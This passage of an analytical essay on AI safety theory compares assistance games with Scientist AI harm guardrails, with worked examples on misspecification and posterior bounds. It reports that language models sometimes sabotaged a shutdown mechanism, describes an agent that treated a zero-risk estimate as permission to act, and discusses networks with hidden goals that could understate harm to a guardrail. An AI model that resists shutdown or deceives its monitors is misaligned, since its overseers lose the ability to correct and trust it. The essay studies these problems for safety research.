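The proposed remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no other choice is then clearly better than deferring if the person is rational, meaning that they apply their aims without error, even if those aims conflict. If the person makes mistakes, an uncertain robot may defer in some cases and not in others.

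In 1,000 simulations where the robot learned a single utility function from 30 noisy preferences, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they only approximated the posterior. But Benavoli and colleagues assume the robot knows how noisy the person's choices are, so the simulations don't test what happens when the robot misjudges that noise.

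Lazarski and Fernández Fisac aim to make a single action enough to identify the person's goal. Their robot models a person who chooses actions to influence a naive robot that expects ordinary behaviour. It then interprets the real person's action as if this modelled person had chosen it. In the block-building task, someone who wanted the other shape would do slightly better with the naive robot by placing the block on top, so placing it on the side signals the intended shape.

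The proof that one round of this reasoning is enough assumes that the person is teaching, is almost perfectly rational, and can send a different signal for every goal without losing any reward. The rationality assumption matters in practice. A robot that gives the intended shape a prior of 20% and imagines a naive robot with a β of 1 changes course only if it assumes that the person's β is above about 2.7. But, like the robot in the park example, a robot that assumes a β this high will sometimes build the wrong shape for someone who isn't teaching.

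Another approach is to make obedience independent of what the robot has inferred about the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can guarantee every standard requirement for a correctable agent in all the environments it considers. It therefore ranks separate safety rewards above the reward for the task. Benavoli and colleagues likewise give shutdown orders absolute priority. They argue that a large fixed bonus for obeying wouldn't be enough, because a robot with enough tasks left could gain more by continuing.

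Such a priority is harder to implement than to state. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's instructions.

Absolute priority also requires the person to be right about when to stop the machine. Benavoli and colleagues assume that human error affects only preferences about the task, because a shutdown order is simple enough to understand. An adult may understand the order and still give it at a bad moment, so they also require the surroundings to be able to cope with the shutdown, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. The toddler's car would need a safe way to stop, or a switch that the toddler can't reach.

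## What a Scientist AI guardrail guarantees when the true theory is missing

A person who reaches for an off switch may know about a danger that is missing from the machine's model. Scientist AI's guardrail can't draw on that knowledge because it estimates harm using only the theories in its hypothesis class. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction, so the case for the guardrail is mostly mathematical.

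The mathematics grew out of a rule that Bengio proposed in 2024 in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. He argued that an AI could act safely if it kept track of every plausible theory and rejected any action that even one of them predicted would cause major harm. If the correct theory is among the plausible ones and predicts harm, the rule blocks the action. Bengio expected the AI's theories to include the correct one, or at least the best one a human could conceive by combining ideas that people have already expressed. But the argument works only if the correct theory is included. If the best humanly conceivable theory fails to predict a harm, the rule can allow the action that causes it.

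In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turned this rule into theorems. They imagine a committee whose members each hold a different theory. All the theories fit the data equally well and one is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member with the correct theory. Deferring to the most pessimistic member never understates the danger, because the highest estimate is at least as high as the correct one. Real theories differ in credibility, so the theorems use the posterior to decide which pessimistic theories to consider.

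### A bound for independent observations

In the easiest case, every observation is an independent draw from the same true distribution, and no two theories predict the same distribution. If the true theory has a prior above zero, its posterior approaches 100% as observations accumulate, and from some point on it stays higher than the posterior of any other theory.

The guardrail then looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. For a proposed action, it multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues proved that after enough observations, this cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. Write $p^*$ and $h^*$ for the true theory's posterior and probability of harm, and $\tilde p$ and $\tilde h$ for the cautious theory's. The proof is one line:

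$$p^*\,\tilde h \;\ge\; \tilde p\,\tilde h \;\ge\; p^*\,h^*$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory has the largest posterior. The right-hand inequality holds because the cautious theory has the largest product in the class, and the class includes the true theory. Dividing by $p^*$ gives $\tilde h \ge h^*$. Both steps would fail if the true theory were missing from the class.

Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 60% and gives a 2% chance of harm, while a rival has a posterior of 40% and gives 10%. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.012 and 0.04, so the guardrail uses the rival's 10%, which overestimates the risk. Earlier in learning, the true theory might have had a posterior of only 10% and predicted a 20% chance of harm from some other action, while the rival had 90% and predicted 3%. The products are then 0.02 and 0.027, so the guardrail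 uses 3%, which underestimates the risk. The theorem guarantees that such underestimates eventually stop, but it doesn't specify how many observations that takes, so a user can't tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

### A floor under the true theory's posterior

Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent data unrealistic. An agent's actions influence what it observes next, for example. Without independence, the true theory's posterior need not approach 100%, but it rarely falls very far. If $i^*$ labels the true theory and $Z_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ observations, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1,

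$$\Pr\Big(P(i^*\mid Z_{1:t})\ \ge\ \delta\,P(i^*)\ \text{ for all } t\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never drops below 1 in 20,000.

The proof tracks the reciprocal of that posterior. For a fair coin, for example, the two theories might be that it is fair and that it lands heads 80% of the time, each with a prior of 1/2. The reciprocal of the posterior of "fair" then starts at 2. A head raises it to 2.6 and a tail lowers it to 1.4. Because the coin is fair, the average after one toss is still 2. Jean Ville proved that if a positive quantity does not rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior.

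That average depends on the theory being true. The 2.6 and the 1.4 average to 2 because heads come up half the time, exactly as the theory predicts. If the coin landed heads 90% of the time, the average would be 2.48, and the posterior of "fair" would tend towards zero, with no positive lower bound.

No higher floor holds in general. Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which a rival theory assigns probability 1 to the first observation being a 1, while the true theory assigns it 5%. The two theories' predictions are identical after that. The 1 appears one time in 20, and when it does, if the true theory had a small prior, its posterior drops to about a twentieth of that prior and stays there.

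### From the floor to a limit on harm

One way to use the floor is to divide the largest product of posterior and probability of harm by $\delta P(i^*)$. This gives a valid upper limit on the true probability of harm, but the limit is often too high to be useful. If the prior $P(i^*)$ is 1 in 1,000 and $\delta$ is 5%, the division multiplies the product by 20,000. A single theory with a posterior of 1% and a 1% chance of harm would then put the limit at 200%.

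Bengio and colleagues get a much better limit from a set of credible theories. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. With posteriors of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the set contains the first three theories. The guardrail uses the highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts. If $\alpha < \delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability, for every action and at every step:

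$$P(\text{harm}\mid \text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{i\,\in\,\text{cautious set}} P(\text{harm}\mid i)$$

Two steps of the proof require the true theory to be among the candidates. First, a lower bound keeps the true theory's posterior above $\alpha$, which is enough to put it in the set because the theories' combined posterior can't exceed one. Second, the highest estimate in the set is a safe limit only because the true theory's estimate is one of those compared.

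The condition on $\alpha$ is hard to meet, since nobody knows the true theory's prior. Scientist AI favours short theories so strongly that a theory of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, has a prior of around $8\times10^{-31}$. For a $\delta$ of 5%, $\alpha$ would have to be below $4\times10^{-32}$. Any serious theory is far longer, so $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller. An $\alpha$ this small admits a vast number of odd theories, some of which will predict disaster from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, and note that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior.

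### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, which the agent can see. Each feature adds either 0 or 1 to the average reward of any arm that has it, and the agent has to learn which. This gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible reward vectors, all equally likely at the start. The reward from each pull varies around the arm's average with a standard deviation of 1.

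If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit at the best arm's expected average reward, about 4.1. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The agent chose arms by the Boltzmann rule for up to 25 steps, and the guardrail removed any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeded a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and setting.

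| Estimate used by the guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| The true probability, which a real system would not know | Almost no explosions at low thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| The average over the posterior | No explosions at low thresholds, frequent ones at higher thresholds, and usually less reward than with the true probability |
| The highest in the cautious set, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because the guardrail rejects almost every arm |
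| The highest in the cautious set, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, with more reward up to a point |
| The cautious theory from the independent-data bound | About as conservative as the cautious set with a low α |

With intermediate values of α, the cautious set performed much like the simple average, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. Even with perfect knowledge, explosions occur at a 10% threshold because the risk is repeated. Taking a 10% risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

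Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the cautious set's estimate was at least as high as the truth. With 1,024 equally likely vectors, the theorem guarantees this with a probability of at least $1-1024\alpha$. That bound is about 90% when α is 0.0001 and is uninformative once α reaches 1/1,024. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough far more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the safer arms, where a guardrail matters less. For arms with a true 50% chance of explosion, a large α usually gave an underestimate.

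In every episode, the true reward vector was one of the 1,024 that the agent considered, and the agent also knew how much rewards varied. The experiment therefore measures how cautious the guardrails are only when the class is right. Suppose instead that one feature adds 4 to the average reward, the explosion limit is unchanged, and an arm has only that feature. Every vector in the class gives the arm an average reward of 0 or 1, so its predicted chance of explosion is at most about 0.1%, while the true chance is about 45%. A guardrail with a 1% threshold would allow this arm at every step, whatever the value of α.

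### What the nearest theories can and can't replace

Bengio and colleagues remark that, when the true theory is missing, their convergence result for independent data can be adapted by replacing the true theory with the theories that have the smallest relative entropy from the truth. This is Berk's theorem again. It describes where the posterior concentrates, but does not establish whether the limit on harm still holds.

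The one-line proof still works if a single nearest theory replaces the true one, but its conclusion is then that the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the nearest theory's. That is reassuring only if the nearest theory is right about harm. As the pump example showed, it can be far off, and here the observations may include nothing about the action in question.

Suppose a factory wants to put a new additive in a cooling system. Without the additive, the system has a 1% chance of a dangerous leak each year, and all the records come from systems without it. The class contains one theory in which the additive has no effect and another in which it doubles the chance of a leak to 2%. In reality, the additive attacks the seals and raises the chance to 30%, but no theory in the class includes that reaction. The guardrail blocks anything with an estimated risk above 5%.

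Both theories predict the existing records perfectly, so both have a relative entropy of zero from the truth, and more records of the same kind would change nothing. The average estimate is 1.5% if the theories are equally likely, and the cautious set's estimate is 2%. The guardrail allows the additive under either estimate. Multiplying the estimates by a safety margin would help in this case, but no margin is large enough in general, because every theory in the class might put the risk at zero.

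If the class instead contains the true theory at a prior of 1 in 1,000, that theory's posterior stays at 1 in 1,000, because it predicts the same records as the others. The average risk is still only about 1.5%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the additive. But if $\alpha$ is below 0.00005, as the bound requires for a $\delta$ of 5%, the cautious set includes the true theory, the risk estimate is 30%, and the guardrail blocks the additive. The bound was designed for this situation, in which the true theory looks improbable but is in the class. This kind of caution can't account for a true theory that the class leaves out.

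Testing the additive would not correct the guardrail's estimate. Suppose the factory runs it in 20 test systems and six leak within a year, as expected at a true rate of 30%. This result favours the 2% theory over the 1% theory by about 56 to 1, but it raises the guardrail's average estimate only from 1.5% to just under 2%. In any case, Bengio and colleagues wanted a guarantee that doesn't depend on dangerous experiments, so the guardrail has to be right about actions that nobody has tried. Bengio points out that several causal models can fit even infinite observational data if the data don't cover every intervention.

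The lower bound on the true theory's posterior doesn't carry over to the nearest theory either. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the only theories are "fair" and "80% heads", with equal priors. "Fair" is nearer to the truth, and its posterior will approach 100% in the long run. But the reciprocal of its posterior rises from 2 to an average of 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.4 × 1.4 = 2.12 after one toss. Ville's result therefore no longer applies, and the proof doesn't limit how far the posterior might fall before then. For dependent data, even the weaker guarantee about the nearest theory's estimate of harm needs a new argument.

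An underestimate of risk can also make an agent more willing to act. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an AI agent that was about to file a dispute to get a video restored. A guardrail of a different design returned a predicted risk of zero. The agent took this as confirmation that it had met all the conditions and went ahead with its plan. If agents treat low estimates as permission in this way, a guardrail that lacks the true theory could make them less cautious.

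### Three distributions and a different theorem

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues tackle another danger, that training might produce a network with something like a hidden goal. Such a network could give falsely low estimates of harm on just those questions where honest ones would stop a harmful plan. Their argument involves three distributions:

- $P^*$ is the true distribution, which governs both how the world works and which data the system receives.
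- $P_n$ is the exact posterior after $n$ records.
- $Q$ is what the trained network outputs.

The theorem concerns only the gap between $Q$ and $P_n$, which is approximation error. Misspecification belongs to the gap between $P_n$ and $P^*$.

To state it, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible networks into bands by training loss, which measures how far a network's answers are from $P_n$. Within each band, some fraction of randomly initialised networks would be dangerous. Call the largest such fraction $R$. Training may make dangerous networks more common within a band than they were at the start, by a factor of at most $C$. Then at every step of training,

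$$\Pr(\text{the network is dangerous})\ \le\ C\,R$$

If at most one network in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. The proof only requires averaging over the bands. The hard part is showing that $C$ and $R$ are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ should be small because training never rewards a network for what happens after it gives an answer. A dangerous network might still share some feature with the networks that training favours, but only by accident. They argue that $R$ should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot could gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical turns in each conversation. If each misjudgment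 had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

They acknowledge that the independence assumption is only illustrative, and that number depends mostly on it. If a single mistaken belief about lonely people caused all 10,000 misjudgments, the probability could be as high as 1%. Their appendix allows for something similar, since dangerous networks could be much more common if the relevant errors lie in directions where a network can vary a lot with little effect on its training loss. They propose testing the claim that $R$ is small by searching for dangerous networks within a band. Finding many would refute the claim, but the search can't prove it even if it finds none.

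### Why errors of the posterior fall outside the theorem

The theorem's definition of "dangerous" compares two policies, deploying the network behind its guardrail and never answering anything:

$$a_H(Q)=\Big[\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \text{guarded network})-\operatorname{logit}P_n(H\mid \text{no answers})\Big]_+$$

Here $H$ is the harmful event, logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the plus sign means a negative difference counts as zero. A network is dangerous if $a_H(Q)$ exceeds a limit that the designers choose. Both probabilities come from $P_n$, so the posterior supplies both the network's training target and the standard for judging its safety.

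In the cooling example, suppose the factory uses the additive if the system answers the factory's question and leaves it out otherwise. With the two theories equally likely, the risk under $P_n$ is 1.5% with an answer and 1% without one, so answering multiplies the odds of a leak by 1.5. If the designers allow the odds to double, a network that matches $P_n$ exactly counts as safe. Under $P^*$, answering raises the risk from 1% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by 42.

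Bengio and colleagues describe the guarantee as relative to $P_n$ and leave open whether $P_n$ identifies the relevant hazards. They defend this choice by describing $P_n$ as what one can reasonably anticipate from the available information. That standard is fair when the information is lacking, since no guardrail can predict a harm that no evidence points to. It is less convincing when the true theory is missing, because a reasoner with a wider class of theories might have anticipated the harm from the same data.

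The theorem also assumes that the exact posterior is safe when deployed behind its own guardrail. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If each of 100 answers raised the odds of harm by 5% and the effects multiplied, the odds would be 131 times as high. Designers would therefore have to limit the total effect as well. But they would measure it with $P_n$ too, so the assumption can hold for the cooling system while the real risk is far above the limit.

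More computing power doesn't close the gap. For readers who doubt their claims about $C$, Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result. As computation grows, $Q$ approaches $P_n$, and the guarded network becomes as safe as the guarded posterior. In the cooling example, the network's estimate approaches 1.5%. Their result on overconfidence also uses $P_n$ as the reference. Confident answers become rare where $P_n$ is uncertain, but a confident answer still counts as suitably cautious if $P_n$ also assigns it high confidence.

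A missing theory therefore affects the two papers' guarantees differently. The 2024 bounds limit harm under the true theory, and their proofs fail without it. The proof of the 2026 theorem never uses realizability, the requirement that the class contain a correct model. The theorem therefore remains true when realizability fails, but we can conclude less from it about the world. Connecting it to real harm requires realizability and enough informative data. It also requires accurate records of harm, a difficulty Bengio and colleagues raise in the 2024 paper.

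LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists one-off honest mistakes among the things the argument doesn't cover. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends backing up the predictor with other, partly independent controls, which could catch some of them. But errors caused by a missing theory may be neither isolated nor rare. If no theory in the class includes the way a chatbot harms its users, $P_n$ itself can misjudge all 10,000 critical turns, without any of the coordination that Bengio and colleagues consider so improbable. A network that copied $P_n$ perfectly would repeat all of those errors, yet it would have zero training loss and count as safe under the theorem.

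## Which assumption is likelier to be false

An assistance game needs a human model that is close to how people choose, and Scientist AI needs a class of theories that contains a correct one. At first glance, the assumption about the human model is much more likely to be false.

### Why a human model is bound to be wrong

Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, behavioural psychology and decision science. The standard human models are short formulas with one or two adjustable numbers, and nobody would expect them to provide such an account. Researchers have also found differences between the behaviour these models generate and that of real people.

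In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published a problem that shows how a formula can fail whatever its settings. People first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million, and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice but the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

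Let $u$ be the value of $1 million and $v$ the value of $5 million, and let winning nothing have value zero. In both choices, the option whose only prize is $1 million is better by $0.11u-0.10v$. A Boltzmann-rational person would therefore pick it equally often in both, for any $u$, $v$ and β. Suppose someone picks it 80% of the time when the prize is certain and 30% of the time when it is unlikely. The nearest hypothesis gives 55% for both, and more data will not improve on that.

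Designers can add a preference for certainty, short-sightedness and other such traits to the formula. Each addition makes the model more accurate, but Skalse and Abate think it will never be realistic to remove every error. They also report that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the human model from data in 2019. A class of models that allowed every possible way of turning goals into behaviour would include the true one, but it would make the goal impossible to identify.

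### What the Church–Turing thesis can support

Scientist AI's assumption (Bengio and colleagues' Requirement 3.11) has a more serious defence, which relies on letting theories be programs of any length. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a program can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following definite rules. Every known scientific model is such a calculation, so some program expresses it.

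This falls short of the requirement. Known scientific models are mostly approximations, so a class could contain all of them and still lack the truth. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes scientific discovery as generally "M-open", a statistical term meaning that the available models are provisional and the truth is not among them. That doesn't refute the requirement, because the class of all programs is vastly larger than the list of models scientists have. But that class contains the true model only if nature itself is computable. The Church–Turing thesis doesn't settle whether it is, because the thesis concerns calculations that people could do.

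The requirement is also very demanding, because a correct theory must reproduce the true distribution of everything in the framework, including which facts end up in the dataset. Suppose that a useful drug succeeds in 80% of trials and a useless one in 5%. If journals publish every trial, three published successes favour "useful" by 4,096 to 1. If journals publish only successes, every published trial is a success whether or not the drug works, so the results by themselves are no evidence. A system with a correct theory of medicine that wrongly assumed journals publish every trial would then be far too confident that the drug works.

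Bengio and colleagues' theories include a causal mechanism for every statement, but no mechanism that determines which statements get recorded. The prior has to model that selection correctly, and allowing longer programs doesn't help.

### A reasoner inside the world it models

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises a more basic objection. A reasoner that is part of the world is smaller than the world, so it can't store an accurate, detailed model of it, whereas someone playing a video game is outside the game and could, in principle, hold all of it in mind. The paper concludes that the true universe is missing from the reasoner's hypothesis space, and that several theoretical guarantees fail as a result.

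For Scientist AI, this objection is mostly about approximation. A short program could generate an enormous world, just as the rules of chess fit on a page but allow more games than anyone could list. Such a program can belong to the hypothesis class, and so have a posterior probability, even if no computer could ever run it. But the trained network has to fit inside the world, so it must rely on approximations.

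Self-reference causes a different problem, which more storage would not solve. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, considers every environment that a program can simulate. AIXI itself is not computable, so those environments do not include a world that contains AIXI. The same problem arises when two ideal reasoners predict each other. Suppose two firms set prices every week, and each uses Bayes' rule to predict the other, considering every strategy that a program can follow. Generally, no program can compute the best response to such broad beliefs, so each firm behaves in a way to which the other assigned zero probability.

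Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each player's beliefs need to contain a grain of truth about the others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why adding a few missing strategies doesn't solve the problem. A player who responds to the enlarged class may adopt a strategy outside it, so the class must already contain the best responses to it.

For decades, researchers found such classes only in narrow cases and proved several impossibility results. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gave the first general answer, using reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that let programs predict their own behaviour without contradiction. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the solution with a class that contains every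 computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. The strategies in this class are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them as closely as desired, but there is no way to compute how close it is.

Ideal reasoners can therefore satisfy realizability, although not with a class of ordinary programs. Real reasoners are easier to accommodate, because both the trained network that people would deploy as Scientist AI and any rival AI system are finite programs. A theory in the class can include both. It may have to be very long unless it describes how to train the network, since writing out a network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits.

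The system's forecasts can also change what they forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road if the published chance of a jam is above 50%, which cuts the real chance to 10%, and otherwise crowd onto it, which raises the chance to 90%. No published number can be right, but a program can still express the true theory, which is the rule for how drivers respond to the forecast. Bengio and colleagues use this fact by treating each published prediction as an intervention, so that the system estimates what would follow from publishing each number. They leave for later work whether their safety results hold when several such predictors interact.

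### Changing mechanisms and unstated harms

A theory that correctly explains the past might still predict the future poorly. Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event shares its causal mechanism with some past event, on the grounds that the laws of physics are the same at all times. This is a safe assumption for physics, but guardrails are used to assess everyday statements, such as whether customers will empty their accounts after reading a rumour. Whether they do depends on banking apps and deposit insurance, both of which change.

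A theory can allow for such changes by making the date or the technology an input to the mechanism. The mechanism then stays constant, but past data may reveal nothing about how it treats inputs that have never occurred. Suppose that under one theory customers always behave the same way, and under another, which takes 20 more bits to write, their behavior changes next January. Both theories fit all existing data equally well, so the odds against a change stay at about a million to one until January. If the change is real, the prior is at fault, because the class already included the correct theory.

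Realizability also doesn't protect against harms that nobody has described, because the guardrail estimates the probability of a harmful event that its designers specify. Bengio and colleagues don't settle which event to specify, and concede that finding one that withstands optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that the choice needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, but the guardrail is the part meant to prevent the harm.

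Records of harm can also mislead the system. Bengio and colleagues describe two theories, one about harm that occurs and one about harm that someone records. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so no evidence can separate them. Suppose harm then occurs and nobody records it. If the theory about actual harm assigned the missing record a 1% probability and the theory about recorded harm assigned it 99%, the odds shift 99-fold towards the wrong theory. A cautious set with a small enough α would probably keep both theories until the first such failure. With both theories in the set, the guardrail could block tampering with the records, provided that the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

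### The price of a wide class

Allowing programs of any length makes the class more likely to contain the truth, but it gives a long true theory almost no prior weight $P(i^*)$. The 2024 limit on harm holds only if $\alpha<\delta\,P(i^*)$. If δ is lowered from the earlier 5% to 1%, α must be below about $8\times10^{-33}$ even for a true theory of only 100 bits.

With α this small, the cautious set includes many theories that copy the true one but add an exception, such as "if anyone opens this valve, the plant explodes". If nobody has ever opened the valve, no data count against the exception, and a theory whose exception takes $k$ extra bits to write keeps a posterior $2^{-k}$ times that of the true theory. If the true theory has half the total posterior, the set includes every theory with an untested exception of up to 105 bits, and one that predicts disaster is enough to block the action.

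That is only about 13 characters, which might not be enough to describe a valve. But the allowance grows with the length of the true theory. If the true theory is $L$ bits long, the set admits exceptions of up to about $L+5$ bits, slightly longer than the theory itself. A realistic theory of the world would be long enough to allow a disaster clause about practically anything, so the guardrail would refuse nearly every action. In the exploding-bandit experiment, an α near zero had this effect with only 1,024 theories.

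Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. This would refute exceptions about actions the mentor takes, but not about actions nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues also hope to work with partial explanations, which might remove the need for one model that is right about everything.

Such exceptions barely affect a guardrail that averages over the posterior, because each has so little weight. But a long true theory also barely affects it until the evidence builds up. If a false theory is 60 bits shorter than the true one, it starts with about $10^{18}$ times as much weight. The true theory needs about 480 observations to catch up if the data separate the two as quickly as tosses of a fair coin separate "fair" from "30% heads", and it never catches up if the data don't separate them.

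### The people inside a theory of the world

Taken literally, Scientist AI's assumption is the more demanding of the two, because it requires a correct account of people and of everything else in the world. For example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must predict how a lonely user will react to a reply, and a correct theory would predict this correctly for every user. It would therefore contain the complete account of human psychology that Skalse and Abate consider out of reach.

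Scientist AI also needs to understand people to learn from what they write. Suppose 1,000 posts repeat a claim, and each post is 1.2 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. If the posters checked the claim independently, the posts together favour it by about $10^{79}$ to 1. If 999 of them copied the first, the posts together favour it by only 1.2 to 1. Bengio and colleagues assume that with enough data, the dominant theories will usually explain people's claims largely by facts about the world, since facts generally cause beliefs. This assumption is itself a modest model of humans, and they say it needs empirical testing.

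The best reply is that Scientist AI learns its model of people and can revise it. Bengio and colleagues want a system that explains human behaviour scientifically instead of imitating it. In Allais's problem, a theory that includes a special attraction to certainty might take 20 more bits to describe than the best Boltzmann theory. If it predicts the 80% and 30% correctly, it would typically become the more probable theory after about 52 pairs of choices. A robot restricted to Boltzmann theories would still predict 55% after a million pairs.

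Assistance games can also use learned human models, as Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistants did with models trained on recordings. But an assistance game must also separate what people want from the mistakes they make, and behaviour alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Scientist AI can often avoid making this distinction. For example, it can predict that a user will stop sleeping without knowing whether the user prefers to stay up all night or does so by mistake.

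Scientist AI has to infer what people really want when the definition of harm depends on it. Suppose designers define harm as leading users to act against their own considered wishes. Two theories might then predict exactly the same behaviour, though harm has occurred under one and not under the other. Bengio and colleagues accept that intentions, thoughts and beliefs are unobservable, and that a system can generally do no better than estimate their probabilities. For harms of this kind, both designs have to rely heavily on the prior.

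### When a false assumption changes a decision

Realizability is probably false too if it has to hold exactly. Each causal mechanism in Scientist AI uses a finite number of random bits. With 50 bits, every probability is a multiple of $2^{-50}$, so a mechanism can't give an event a chance of exactly one third. Alan Turing's 1936 work, which Bengio and colleagues cite in defence of the requirement, also implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. If the system's language includes a statement about whether each program stops, no program can work out which of those statements are true.

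Neither failure should worry a safety engineer. The error in the probability is less than $10^{-15}$, and detecting it would take more than $10^{30}$ observations. Designers could leave the unanswerable statements out of the language, and few decisions about harm are likely to depend on them.

In the cooling example, by contrast, the class had only two theories, and both left out the reaction and were badly wrong about the leak. A class of all programs would include a theory that describes how the additive attacks the seals, if the chemistry is computable. The guardrail could still miss the danger if that theory had too little weight or if the network never found it, but neither fault would be misspecification.

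It is usually better to have a poor prior than a false model. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that in models with a fixed, finite set of parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally can't repair a wrong model. That result doesn't automatically apply to Scientist AI, because its class of theories is infinite, and it would still need data that distinguish the dangerous theory from the harmless ones. An assistance game with a fixed human model lacks even this prospect of improving with more data.

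Some errors in a human model, such as a constant but wrong β, don't change the ranking of options. But people are often short-sighted or misunderstand their options, and these errors can reverse the ranking. So for open-ended tasks, the human model is more likely to be false, and more likely to be false in a way that changes what the machine does.

The comparison can reverse when the tasks differ. Skalse and Abate say their pessimism might not apply to very narrow domains. A robot learning which of five lunches someone prefers can manage with a crude human model, as long as the person usually picks the one they like, but a guardrail judging a chemical nobody has made before needs a theory that is right about that chemical.

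## Which error is harder to detect

A false assumption does less harm if someone notices it in time. As the earlier coin example showed, Bayesian updating does not by itself reveal a false assumption, so detecting one requires a separate test.

### The posterior predictive check

The standard test is the posterior predictive check. As *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) explains, the analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, runs the model forward, and compares the simulated data with the real data. The learner in the coin example saw 50 heads in 100 tosses but concluded that the coin lands heads 30% of the time. If it simulates many sets of 100 tosses from its posterior, most will have between 21 and 39 heads and almost none will have 50, so the model is clearly wrong.

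Whether a check detects an error depends on which statistic the analyst compares. Suppose 100 tosses alternate strictly between heads and tails. A fair-coin model passes a check on the number of heads, which is exactly 50, but fails a check on the number of switches, because a fair coin would produce all 99 about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), which applies these checks to statistical programs written by language models, proves that enough simulations will expose an error that changes the chosen statistic. More simulations won't help if the error leaves that statistic unchanged.

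Analysts can also check a model before fitting it, by asking whether the real data fall within the range the model can simulate. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends this as a quick first step but warns that it can miss subtler mismatches.

### Misfits in human behaviour

An assistance game provides plenty of data for such checks, because the human model makes a prediction about every action the person takes. In the example based on Allais's problem, the nearest Boltzmann-rational model predicted a rate of 55% for both choices. After 100 choices of each kind, the real rates of 80% and 30% would each be about five standard errors from that prediction.

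A robot can also run this kind of check while it learns. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a robot infers β together with the goal instead of fixing β in advance. If the person's goal is missing from the robot's list, their behaviour looks erratic under every goal on the list, and the inferred β is low.

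For example, suppose a robot's reward model scores one road one unit higher than another. A driver who takes the higher-scoring road 98% of the time has an apparent β of ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. If the driver is instead avoiding a school, and this happens to put them on the higher-scoring road only 55% of the time, their apparent β is about 0.2.

Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on a robot arm that moved a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included 19 ways of weighting three features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to show it what they wanted.

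| What people tried to do | Was it on the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with a high β, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
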